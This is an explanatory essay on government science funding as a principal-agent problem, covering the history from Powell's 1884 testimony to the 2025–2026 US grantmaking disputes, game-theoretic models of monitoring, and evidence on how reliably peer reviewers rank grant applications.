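# Government funding of science as a principal-agent problem

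## What makes science funding a principal-agent problem?

Governments pay for much of the world's basic research, but the officials who hand out the money can rarely do that research themselves and often cannot judge it. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) who knows more about the task and may want something different from it. Patients have the same problem with doctors, and legislatures have it with bureaucracies. Science funders have tried to manage it with peer review, conditions on grants, audits and rules against fraud.

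The difficulty is much older than principal-agent theory. In December 1884 Major John Wesley Powell, who ran the US Geological Survey, testified before the Allison Commission, a joint commission of Congress examining four federal scientific bureaus that together spent about $3 million a year and seemed to overlap. Powell said that researchers must constantly change course, and that it was therefore "impossible to directly restrict or control" research by law. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, takes this line as a starting point. The Survey's own history, *The Colorado River Region and John Wesley Powell*, gives the reasoning. Builders who apply known principles can follow a plan, but nobody can completely plan a search for new facts without already knowing them.

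Powell was hardly a neutral witness, since the commission was investigating his own fast-growing bureau. By 1890 the bureau was the largest and best-supported government research organization in the world, according to *The Survey in Nineteenth-Century American Geology* (Turner, 1987). Two months before the hearings, Powell had made an even bolder claim to the National Academy of Sciences, in *The Organization and Plan of the United States Geological Survey*. He wrote that statutes and superiors could control only a scientific bureau's finances and general purposes. The methods belonged to the specialists, and the country's body of scientists had the final authority to approve or condemn them.

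*Congressmen and scientists in the making of science policy* (Guston 1994) describes how the commission pressed for itemized appropriations and more control over personnel, and how closely it looked into pay, printing and food. Members even asked about the coffee at the army's school for weather observers. This scrutiny makes sense because a congressman could read a printing bill but could not tell whether a monograph on fossils was any good. Guston cites the theorist Stephen Turner, who made the more general point that patrons who cannot follow the substance of research rely on what they can follow, such as personal trust, public assurances and tidy accounts.

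### The terms

Guston (1996), in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy*, framed Powell's difficulty as the question of how nonscientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided.

A principal wants a task done but cannot do it directly. Congress, for example, may want a treatment for a disease but cannot run a laboratory. An agent takes on the task in return for money, recognition or some other reward, as when a university biologist accepts a grant to study that disease. The agent knows things about the work, or about itself, that the principal does not, which is called information asymmetry. The biologist may know within a month that a promising line of work has stalled, while the funder finds out from the final report, if at all.

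Adverse selection is the risk of picking the wrong agent because the principal cannot tell who is best. The Allison Commission faced this problem with paleontology. Alexander Agassiz, who headed Harvard's Museum of Comparative Zoology, argued that private individuals and learned societies could do this work as well as the Survey and more cheaply. Powell replied that a hundred millionaires could not do the research the government was doing. Both men had a stake in the decision and knew far more than the congressmen who had to choose between them.

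Moral hazard is the risk that an agent, once funded, will slack, cheat or pursue other goals because nobody can easily watch it. Guston's example is "bootstrapping", the old laboratory practice of holding back funds from one project to spend on another, usually a more exploratory one. The public doesn't obviously lose by this, since the diverted money may well go to the better idea. But the funder did not choose that idea and may never hear of it, so it cannot tell a good diversion from a bad one.

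Some scientists will dislike the word "agent" because it can sound like "subordinate". Guston's 1996 article concluded that the framework threatens neither scientific autonomy nor scientific truth. Braun and Guston (2003) point out in *Principal–agent theory and research policy* that principals can also break the agreement, for instance by failing to deliver all the resources they agreed to.

Limited evidence suggests that scientists rarely shirk. Caswill's *Principals, agents and contracts* (2003) examined the awards of nine public funders in six countries and one supranational funder. Braun and Guston report that it found funders rarely monitored their awards and scientists had considerable freedom, which almost none abused. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study was exploratory, and funders that rarely monitor awards are unlikely to detect abuse. Scientists probably behave well because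 they expect to apply for funding again.

In 1998, the Dutch science-policy scholar Barend van der Meulen modeled the relationship between funder and scientist as a game. The funder can trust or monitor, and the scientist can comply or slack. A trusted scientist is tempted to slack, which gives the funder a reason to monitor. Monitoring gives the scientist a reason to comply, but monitoring a compliant scientist wastes money, so the funder goes back to trusting. No pair of choices is stable in a single round, but cooperation can hold once both sides expect to deal with each other for years.

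The framework has its critics. In the journal issue that Braun and Guston introduced, the sociologist Elizabeth Shove found that the funders and directors of several research programs had very little influence over the scientists in them. Researchers used the programs for their own purposes and joined many at once. Braun and Guston answer that the theory already covers this case, because having several agents helps a principal only when the agents compete, and these cooperated. Their answer is fair, but it concedes that a principal may hold the money and still control very little.

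### From the voter to the laboratory

Guston describes a chain in which voters delegate to elected representatives, who delegate to executive agencies, which delegate to the people and institutions that receive grants and contracts. Each link has its own information asymmetry. An agency is both an agent that must convince the legislature its money is well spent and a principal that must get good work from researchers who know more than its own staff. Some agencies answer to scientists as well as to politicians, and Guston calls these boundary organizations.

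The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency. It runs its own laboratories but spends much more on awards to outside researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), founded in 1950, supports basic research in most other fields of science and engineering. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that brings together Britain's research councils and its innovation agency. The European Union's European Research Council (ERC) funds projects in any field, proposed by the researchers themselves.

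Governments mostly fund science through grants and contracts. A grant supports a project the researcher has designed, and usually commits the researcher to an effort rather than a particular result. A contract buys something the government has specified, such as a data set or a clinical trial. Caswill treats both as contracts in the economist's sense, because each delegates resources to the recipient under agreed terms.

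Whatever the form, Guston argues that the patron needs assurance about the integrity and productivity of research. Research is productive if it advances knowledge, and often it must also serve some further purpose, such as public health, defense or economic growth. Integrity means that scientists do the work honestly. This matters practically because a fraudulent study can be used in developing a drug, a regulation or a weapon, and can waste the time of everyone who builds on it. It also matters symbolically, because liberal democracies have long held science up as a model of free cooperation, and if the public cannot trust science, it may doubt whether it can trust anything else.

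Neither idea has a fixed meaning. An article with unsupported claims may look like fraud to a congressional investigator and like ordinary overreach to another researcher in the field.

### Why research is harder to delegate than most services

A research funder cannot compare bids as a city can when it hires a firm to collect rubbish. Nor can it tell as quickly whether the work has been done, whereas a city's residents will notice within a week if the bins are full.

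Nobody sells basic research on an open market, so there is no market price for comparison. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that this lack of a price gives government bureaus their power over legislatures. In his account, a single committee deals with a single bureau, and the bureau knows what its services cost but the committee does not, so the bureau gets a larger budget than a well-informed committee would approve. Guston sees something similar in academic science, where government is almost the only buyer and universities are almost the only sellers.

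Results are also hard to predict, and this undermines the most natural remedy, which is to pay for success. Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, lists five features that make innovation costly to delegate: it is risky, unpredictable, slow, dependent on human effort, and hard to compare with other projects. The paper is about private firms, but the list fits public research at least as well. In its basic model the payoff from a project equals the agent's effort plus luck, and the principal sees only the payoff. The principal offers a salary plus a share, α, of whatever the project yields. A bigger share draws out more effort, but it also exposes the agent to more luck, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that. The best share is

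α = 1 / (1 + r·k·σ²)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, k measures how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the luck. Set r and k to 1. A routine project with a variance of 0.25 then calls for a share of 0.8, and a wild one with a variance of 9 calls for a share of 0.1. Pay by results makes least sense where results are least predictable.

Holmström concludes that the principal must then rely more on watching the agent directly, which science funders do badly. A science funder is also worse off than the principal in his model, because the model assumes a payoff that both sides can verify and write into a contract, and a new theorem or a reclassified fossil rarely has one.

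The benefits of basic research often come long after the grant has closed and tend to be indirect, arriving through the students a laboratory trains or the products other companies sell. Even a patient funder will struggle to trace a benefit back to one award.

Finally, the people best able to judge a scientist's work are other scientists in the same field. Powell presented this as a safeguard, but it is less reassuring for the principal. Under peer review, researchers judge each other's proposals and papers, so the agents are chosen by members of the same pool. These reviewers may be the applicant's rivals or friends, and they share an interest in the field getting more money. A patient who doubts one doctor can only ask another with the same training, but will at least find out whether the treatment worked, while a legislature often won't find out whether the research it funded was any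 good.

### From trust to "collaborative assurance"

For roughly three decades after the Second World War, the United States mostly dealt with this problem by trusting scientists. In 1988 the physicist Harvey Brooks described the arrangement as "a promise of social benefits in exchange for an unusual degree of self-governance" and money free of strings (quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). People in science policy call it the social contract for science, and they usually trace it to Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. Bush insisted on preserving freedom of inquiry in his 1945 report, *Science The Endless Frontier*, but he didn't use the phrase "social contract" there, as Guston notes in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000).

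Guston finds four shared assumptions behind the postwar policy:

- the federal government and the universities were partners in basic research;
- scientists who received public money had integrity;
- results would turn easily into economic and other benefits;
- politics and science would stay apart.

The government relied on two beliefs in place of the monitoring and incentives used in other contracts. It believed that scientists would police themselves, so integrity would come automatically. It also believed in the "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research, then to products and finally to social benefit, so productivity would come automatically too.

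In the book's second chapter, *Understanding the Social Contract for Science*, Guston draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that closing the knowledge gap between a principal and an expert agent can be very expensive. When it is, a simple contract with no monitoring may be the sensible choice.

The trust broke down on both counts in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Congressional committees began to examine cases of scientific misconduct. Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, assured them that scientists handled such cases in an "effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Congress was not persuaded and required research institutions to have procedures for handling allegations. Later, pressure from Representative John Dingell led NIH to set up an office to oversee them.

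Meanwhile the American economy was doing poorly, and Congress suspected that university and federal laboratories were contributing too little to commercial innovation. The Stevenson-Wydler and Bayh-Dole Acts of 1980 and the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 moved intellectual property rights from the government to the institutions and researchers it funded. An inventor could now earn royalties from a discovery made with public money. Royalties are the kind of incentive recommended in principal-agent theory, and the social contract had not included such incentives.

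Guston calls the new arrangement "collaborative assurance". The government monitors integrity and productivity and offers incentives for them, rather than taking them for granted. It does this through offices where scientists work alongside lawyers, educators and licensing experts. Scientists benefit too, because an office that investigates misconduct protects them from politicians who might otherwise investigate it themselves.

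The break was probably less clean than this account makes it seem. Guston acknowledges earlier fights over the loyalty of grantees in the 1950s, NIH's accountability around 1960 and the usefulness of basic research a few years later, but holds that none of them shook the underlying assumption. Guston also calls the new policy haphazard. The old language remained in use too, with Brooks still describing the contract in 1988, years after Guston says it ended.

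By October 2025, *Issues in Science and Technology* was calling the contract "clearly defunct", but for other reasons, including federal cuts and a shift toward industry and defense research outside the universities. In *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), the White House calls for fundamental change in how the government allocates, distributes and assesses research money. According to *Physics World*, the report favors fewer and smaller awards to universities and large investments in industry and non-profits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has also argued that the sums involved require more public accountability and oversight. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, disputes much of Kratsios's case, including the evidence that science is slowing down.

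Much of this is, in Guston's terms, a dispute about adverse selection, or which agents the public should hire and who should hire them. Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* (2025) describes a 2025 executive order that centralized federal grantmaking and tied research more closely to the president's priorities. The order strengthens the president as a principal but does not help him judge the science. Congress and the voters are also principals, and they may not want the same things.

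## Who stands between the government and the scientist?

Most governments don't choose research projects themselves. They usually add a link to the chain of delegation by giving the money to a research council or funding agency, which decides which scientists get it.

Braun and Guston offer several reasons for placing a funding agency between the government and scientists. Ordinary ministries have few contacts in science, whereas a funding agency works with researchers every day and can pool what they know. An agency also saves politicians effort. A health minister who wants more research on dementia can give one council a budget and a mandate instead of bargaining with hundreds of laboratories. Politicians can also influence a council more easily than they can influence scientists, because the council depends on them directly and has a formal duty to serve their interests.

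That duty guarantees very little, because the council knows more than the minister and its staff spend their days with the scientists they are supposed to steer.

### Capture from either side

Braun (1993), in *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies?*, compared mission agencies, which promote and conduct research for a public purpose, in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. These agencies drifted into cooperative, "almost symbiotic" relationships with the scientists they paid, because an agency needs scientists to apply for funding, review each other's applications and accept its programs as worthwhile. If scientists stay away, the agency has nothing to show the minister.

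Braun called such agencies a "double-edged sword" for politicians. Their close ties to scientists make scientists more willing to accept a political research program, but also give them a say in its content. Policy then depends on compromise and coalition-building inside the agency. A minister who asked for dementia research could end up with a program of basic cell biology labeled as dementia research.

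In this triangle, politicians delegate to the agency and the agency delegates to scientists. Braun thought it too simple to treat these delegations as separate, because each relationship affects the other. If an agency favors scientists, politicians will change how they control it. If politicians use their formal authority to make the agency comply, scientists will reconsider how they cooperate with it. An agency does best when it can balance the two sides, which requires considerable independence from both.

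After the Second World War, scientists' interests seemed to have captured the research councils. By 2003, Braun and Guston thought political interests were increasingly capturing them. They expected neither condition to last, because each unsettles the relationship among government, agencies and scientists and leads agencies to seek a new balance. But they offer no measure of capture, so it is hard to tell whether a council has been captured or has followed good advice.

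Van der Meulen's 2003 study of the Norwegian research council, which handles every type of funding, treated the companies, hospitals and ministries that use research as a "fourth party". Contacts with these users helped to explain why the council's divisions differed in how far they accepted strategic funding.

### A game with several stable outcomes

In Van der Meulen's earlier game, the funder chooses to trust or monitor, and the scientist chooses to comply or slack. If they play only once, no pair of choices is stable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scientist gains 2 by slacking and loses 10 if caught, while the funder spends 1 on monitoring and saves 4 by catching a slacker.

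The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. The funder monitors one time in five, because the expected penalty for slacking (10 × 1/5) then equals the scientist's gain of 2. The scientist slacks one time in four, because the expected saving from monitoring (4 × 1/4) then equals its cost.

Heavier penalties do not reduce slacking in this game. If the penalty for getting caught were 20, the funder would monitor half as often and the scientist would still slack one time in four. Slacking depends on what monitoring costs relative to what it saves. If monitoring cost 3 instead of 1, the scientist would slack three times in four. Research is expensive to monitor relative to what monitoring saves.

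Repeated funding changes this, because a scientist who slacks today risks losing future grants. If that risk outweighs the gain from slacking, the scientist complies and the funder can trust them. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the future grants must be worth more than 20 to outweigh a gain of 2. That is plausible for a young professor who lives on grants, but less so for someone about to retire.

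According to Braun and Guston, van der Meulen found four structures that can hold cooperation in place:

- a funding agency that balances the two sides;
- peer review, which both sides have an interest in using;
- a consensus on the goals of policy;
- competition among scientists, organized by the government.

More than one arrangement can be stable, so countries may settle into different ones and find them hard to leave, which van der Meulen called path-dependency. But each lasts only as long as both sides want it. Peer review suits politicians when it gives them a judgment they can defend, but only until they dislike the reviewers' choices.

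### Five ways to delegate

Governments want the greatest public benefit from research, but they also want to respect scientists' independence. *Lasting tensions in research policy-making* (Braun, 2003) describes five ways of handling this conflict.

| Mode | How it works | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind delegation | The government provides money and scientists decide how to use it | Scientists keep their independence and officials have little to administer | Officials cannot tell whether the public benefits |
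| Incentives | The government offers money for topics it cares about | Some scientists move toward public goals without orders | Scientists can relabel work they would have done anyway |
| Steady state | Budgets stop growing and the government sets firmer priorities | More research addresses society's needs | The conflict with scientists' independence remains |
| Contract | The government agrees with scientists on what they will deliver | Goals become explicit and users get a say | Officials must know what to ask for |
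| Networks | The state helps scientists and users to organize joint work | Scientists gain their own reasons to care about users' problems | The government gives up much of its control |

Contracts and networks are meant to change how much scientists think they lose by working on somebody else's problem. A chemist who spends three years on battery recycling, for instance, may publish less in the journals that matter for promotion. Extra money does not make up for that, so the chemist may take the money and carry on as before. The chemist is less tempted to do this if the university starts to reward work with industry, or if the chemist has worked beside battery engineers long enough to find their problem interesting.

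It is less clear whether contracts achieve this. Braun argues that both contracts and networks can make moral hazard less likely. Yet Braun and Guston, introducing the same article, write that the "market-oriented" approach increases moral hazard and that networks are the promising option. If "market-oriented" means contracts, as it seems to, the two accounts are hard to reconcile. A contract could plausibly reduce moral hazard by making user-oriented work more attractive, but also increase it by encouraging scientists to deliver only what the contract specifies.

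### Answering to both sides

Guston's solution to the instability is the boundary organization, which answers to both politicians and scientists as its principals. An ordinary council needs scientists' goodwill but doesn't have to answer to them. Guston's examples include the US Office of Research Integrity, which deals with misconduct, and the Office of Technology Transfer.

Such organizations rely on what sociologists call boundary objects, things that people from different communities can work on together without giving up their own identities. A patent is a plausible example. A congressman can see it as evidence that research produces useful results, while the inventor gets credit and perhaps royalties.

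Double accountability should make capture harder, because the side losing out is entitled to complain. It could also produce stalemate, or let the organization's staff play one principal off against the other.

Governments delegate advice as well as research, and with advice the difficulty is knowing which experts to believe. *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy, revisited* (Guston, 2003) examines the US Report on Carcinogens, a list published every two years of substances that cause or may cause cancer in people. Congress needed a reliable agent for this work, and the National Toxicology Program became the intermediary under explicit terms.

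Guston followed the program's review of the sweetener saccharin in the late 1990s. Saccharin was on the list because it had caused bladder tumors in rats, and the reviewers had to decide whether that result applied to people. Guston read the documents, watched two public meetings of the program's advisory committee and interviewed seven of its nine members in confidence. He found that the agents shirked despite the explicit terms.

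A scientific adviser can shirk by answering the wrong question, even after reading every study. For example, a committee member deciding whether saccharin should stay on the National Toxicology Program's list in the Report on Carcinogens might consider how the public would react to its removal. Written criteria reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it, because someone has to judge whether the evidence meets them. The program removed saccharin from the list in 2000, but even if that decision was correct, it would not show that the process worked as Congress intended.

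A single review cannot show how common such shirking is. Braun and Guston are fairly hopeful. They conclude from the study that mediation, procedures and market-like mechanisms can help policy-makers choose among advisers, though they acknowledge that principal-agent theory is not a complete theory of scientific advice.

### Does the theory fit science?

Elizabeth Shove's criticism is the hardest to answer. *Principals, agents and research programmes* (2003) draws on research programs run by the UK, the European Union and the European Science Foundation. Shove grants that principal-agent theory can describe researchers who move between programs and use them for their own ends, since it already includes the idea of shirking. But Shove thinks it cannot capture the cumulative and collective consequences of all these relationships.

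Suppose five funders each run a program on the future of cities, and the same researchers win grants from all five. Over ten years those researchers build a field with its own journals and view of which questions matter, and the next funder consults them when it designs a program. This can happen without any principal asking for it or any agent breaking a contract.

Braun and Guston reply that these agents cooperated when they should have competed. This explains why the funders had weak control, but it does not explain what the researchers built together, which was Shove's point.

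Scientists influence what the government wants, and a funder often learns what to ask for from the people it is about to pay. The theory can also seem to overlook this and describe influence running only from the funder to the scientist. Braun and Guston accept that it runs both ways. By their account, Guston's 1996 article already treated the relationship as a "two-way street", with some autonomy on both sides, and in Braun's triangle influence runs in both directions along each side. In the same journal issue as Shove, Norma Morris looked at the relationship from the laboratory and found that funding agencies and other features of the system cushion scientists, so that they can work without feeling that they are merely agents.

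Constructivists, who study how people make scientific knowledge and decide what counts as science, doubt that the line between science and everything else is fixed. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn described it as fluid and ambiguous. A toxicologist who votes on whether to list a sweetener is arguably doing science and politics at once, so it is unclear who is delegating to whom. Guston takes this as a useful corrective and builds it into the boundary organization, whose staff decide case by case where the line falls. Braun and Guston still prefer principal-agent theory because they find constructivism not rigorous or economical enough.

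These replies make the theory much less predictive. It started with two parties and a clear prediction, that agents with hidden information will tend to shirk. Once it includes a third and fourth party and influence in every direction, it can describe almost any outcome after the fact. It is still useful for asking who knows what and who can penalize whom.

### Washington takes back discretion

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). Its stated reasons include results that outside researchers cannot reproduce, accusations of data falsification, high overhead costs and grants for causes the president opposes.

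The order puts political appointees between the reviewers and the award. Each agency head must name a senior appointee to set up a review process. Before the agency issues an award, an appointee or designee must discuss the applications with the review panel or program office. Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". A science grant still needs review by at least one expert in the field, but that expert can be the agency's own program officer.

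Under the order, agencies may keep using peer review as long as its recommendations "remain advisory". Reviewers had generally only advised before, but the agency officials who made the final decision usually followed their advice. Now appointees may not "ministerially ratify or routinely defer to" anyone's recommendations and must use their own judgment. They must also review awards every year, with some way of holding the officials who selected them accountable, which gives program officers a personal reason to be careful about backing unpopular projects.

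There is a democratic case for this. Öberg's *The role of research councils in democratic governance* contrasts two ideals, one that gives councils some autonomy so that researchers have a voice and another that puts the will of the people first. Voters elect the president but not review panels. A ban on routine deference is also a plausible remedy for the kind of capture Braun described.

But the order moves the decision to people who know less about the science. In a joint comment, the think tanks Niskanen and IFP pointed out that a senior appointee's responsibilities cover more fields than any one person could evaluate. They agreed that public research money should follow political priorities, but called this change the "wrong tool". The change also creates another agent, the appointee, whom the public must trust to pursue its interests.

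In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed similar rules for the whole government. According to Vergano (2026), *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, the 412-page draft would require political appointees to approve all research awards and would let agencies end grants at their own discretion.

OMB received nearly 500,000 comments. Most opposed moving away from independent peer review, according to *Higher Education Groups Warn OMB Rule Would Shift Grant Decisions* (2026) by the American Council on Education, which represents universities and also opposes the rule. Universities and scientists have a stake in these grants, so the count is a better guide to the agents' resistance than to public opinion. The Federation of American Scientists asked OMB to drop political review, or at least to set deadlines for it, publish the criteria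 and explain decisions in writing. Those conditions would let outsiders monitor the appointees.

A major court ruling dealt with ending grants rather than choosing them. Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia had sued in June 2025, before the order, over an existing rule that lets agencies end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". In her *Memorandum & Order* of July 2026, Judge Indira Talwani held that agencies cannot use this rule to end grants because of priorities they adopted after making the award. She reasoned that the requirement to announce priorities when inviting applications would have little point if agencies could change them at any time.

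The ruling protects researchers from a principal who changes the task halfway through, but it has limits. The president can still set priorities for new grants. Anyone challenging a past termination must go to the Court of Federal Claims instead. The defendants included NSF but not the health department, which runs NIH. And Talwani was interpreting the current rule, which OMB wants to rewrite.

Some agencies are already acting in line with the order. In the research policy newsletter *August 21, 2026*, Borghi (2026) noted that the Education Department has proposed letting itself favor applicants who charge less overhead, a preference the order calls for. Borghi also cited a *Nature* report that NSF would make about 30% fewer new research grants in 2026 than in 2025 and move the money to the White House's Grand Research Challenges.

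Congress has blocked OMB's rule until December 11 through a stopgap funding law signed on September 2, 2026. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

Later that month the White House considered going further. Goddard (2026), in *White House Moves to Take Control of NIH Grants*, relayed a *New York Times* report of a draft order to create an outside committee that could veto NIH awards that conflicted with the president's agenda. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee, wrote to the White House to object. The White House dropped the plan a day later, according to an unnamed source in Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026).

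Braun and Guston note that having several principals tends to favor the agent, and scientists did find allies in Congress against the White House. That protection is temporary. In early December 2026, OMB had still not published a final rule. Collins and some House Democrats supported extending the block, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*, but an appeal to scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the proposed funding bills would extend it. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it has reviewed the comments, and the rule could generally take effect 30 days later.

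## How can a funder choose among researchers it cannot judge?

Most research funders deal with adverse selection by asking other scientists. An official who cannot tell a promising cancer project from a hopeless one sends both to cancer researchers and funds the one they prefer. Funders award more than 95% of academic medical research money through this kind of peer review, according to Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*

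Reviewers know much more than the funding official does, but they often disagree. Their choices may be only slightly better than chance, and reviewing takes a lot of work.

### An application's route through NIH

Suppose a biologist asks NIH for an R01, its standard research project grant, to study how tumors hide from the immune system. NIH staff assign the application to a study section, a panel of scientists who review one area of research. They also assign it to the institute that would pay, probably the National Cancer Institute.

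About three members of the study section read the application closely. Each writes a critique and gives a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), according to *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019). The panel then usually drops the weaker applications. At the meeting, the assigned reviewers present the rest and try to resolve their disagreements. The panel then scores each application, and NIH averages the scores.

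Some panels are more generous than others, so NIH also converts the average score into a percentile, which ranks the application against others the same panel has recently reviewed. A percentile of 8 means about 8% scored better.

The institute's advisory council, which includes scientists and members of the public, then conducts a second review. It rarely rescores the science and mainly considers whether the first review was sound and whether the project fits the institute's priorities. The institute's director traditionally makes the final decision, although the 2025 executive order adds political review. Institutes have usually funded applications in order of percentile until the money ran out, and researchers call the cutoff the payline.

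A director who oversees thousands of projects cannot follow an argument about one tumor protein but can read a ranking. The ranking helps only if better projects tend to get better scores.

### What imperfect reviewers are worth

A simple model shows how much a funder can gain from reviewers who make mistakes. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each reviewer's score equals the proposal's quality plus a random error. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in quality. It also equals the correlation between two reviewers' independent scores for the same proposals.

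Averaging several reviewers cancels some of the error. With n reviewers, the reliability of the average is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the funder picks the proposals with the best average scores, the expected quality of the funded set is

√R × i

Here √R is the correlation between the average score and true quality. The selection intensity, i, is how far above average the funded group would be if reviewers made no errors, and it depends only on the share of proposals funded. For the top 10%, i is 1.755.

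*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between human reviewers of British applications, which is a realistic value for r. With three reviewers, R is then 0.72/1.48, or about 0.49, and the expected quality of the funded set is about 1.22.

| How the funder chooses the top 10% | Reliability | Expected quality of funded set |
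|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 |
| 1 reviewer | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 3 reviewers | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| 6 reviewers | 0.65 | 1.42 |
| 12 reviewers | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Perfect review | 1 | 1.755 |

Three rather unreliable reviewers therefore take the funder about 70% of the way from a lottery to a perfect choice. Using twelve would quadruple the work and add only 0.34.

The model overstates the benefit of peer review because it assumes that reviewers make independent errors. Reviewers in one field may all favor fashionable methods or famous laboratories, and averaging their scores cannot remove a bias they share. If their shared idea of quality has a correlation of only 0.5 with what the funder wants, the gain from three reviewers halves to 0.61, and adding reviewers cannot raise it above 0.88.

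### How far reviewers agree

The British figure is fairly typical. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. The funders averaged three to five reviews per application, which raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. They would need 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

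Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adjusting the scores of harsh reviewers would do little to reduce it. Most of the variation arose over particular applications, as when one reviewer sees a bold idea and another sees a flaw in the method. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about.

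Forscher and colleagues found even less agreement when they tested NIH review, using 412 scientists' reviews of 48 R01 proposals, about 26 for each proposal. They estimated that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take twelve to reach 0.5. In the model, a reliability of 0.2 reduces the expected quality of the funded set from 1.22 to 0.78.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the same application. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

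Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, found that discussion made review panels look more reliable than they were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so a proposal's score depended on which panel reviewed it.

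These results partly reflect the choice of proposals. NIH had eventually funded every project in Forscher's experiment, and every project in Pier's, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers who can easily tell a good proposal from a terrible one will look unreliable if they never see the terrible ones. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a narrow set of proposals often gives an estimated reliability of zero even when reliability across all proposals is adequate.

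In the selection model, if the spread of quality halves and reviewers make the same errors as before, one reviewer's reliability drops from 0.24 to 0.07. Forscher's estimate works out to about 0.08 for a single reviewer, so the NIH reviewers may have been no worse than the British ones.

This is only partly reassuring, because a funder with a payline of 10% has to make its hardest decisions among good proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding cutoff and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Chance explains some of that gap, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones.

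Reviewers can give similar marks and still be unable to rank the proposals. If every proposal deserves about 90 out of 100, they will agree closely and tell the funder almost nothing about which to choose. Among the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers disagreed least also had the lowest reliability. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a European Union program for researchers' training and careers, but this does not by itself show that they could reliably rank the proposals.

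### Do better scores lead to better research?

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with research results for 137,215 R01 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution so that reviewers would get no credit for merely rewarding a strong CV.

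A review score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the CVs did not show. The economist Lars Lefgren said in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

Critics pointed out that many of these grants scored too poorly to be funded today, when funding cutoffs seldom go beyond the 20th percentile. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better. Within this range, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the half of these projects with the better percentiles, a project in the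 more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if NIH had chosen at random.

Citations vary so much that hardly anything known in advance could predict them for a single grant, so the 1% doesn't mean the scores are almost worthless. On average, each percentile point was associated with a difference of about 10 citations, so a ten-point difference meant nearly 100, when the typical grant earned about 128. This matters to a funder with thousands of grants, though it does little for an applicant who misses by one point. The true effect may be smaller, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of each award. Paylines fell over the period while citations per paper rose, which could produce some of the correlation.

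Neither analysis could include the projects that NIH rejected. If reviewers turn down strange ideas that would have succeeded, nobody will find them in data on funded grants.

### What happens to those who just miss

A mistake near the funding cutoff would do little harm if the rejected applicant could easily win the next time. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff for the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who have recently finished a PhD. The two groups had nearly identical scores.

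Over the next eight years, the near-winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the near-losers, a difference of about €180,000. About 26% of the near-winners won a midcareer grant, compared with 10% of the near-losers. But publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff, so better research did not seem to explain the gap. Much of it arose because the losers were less likely to apply again; only 40% of them applied for the midcareer grant, compared with 59% of the winners.

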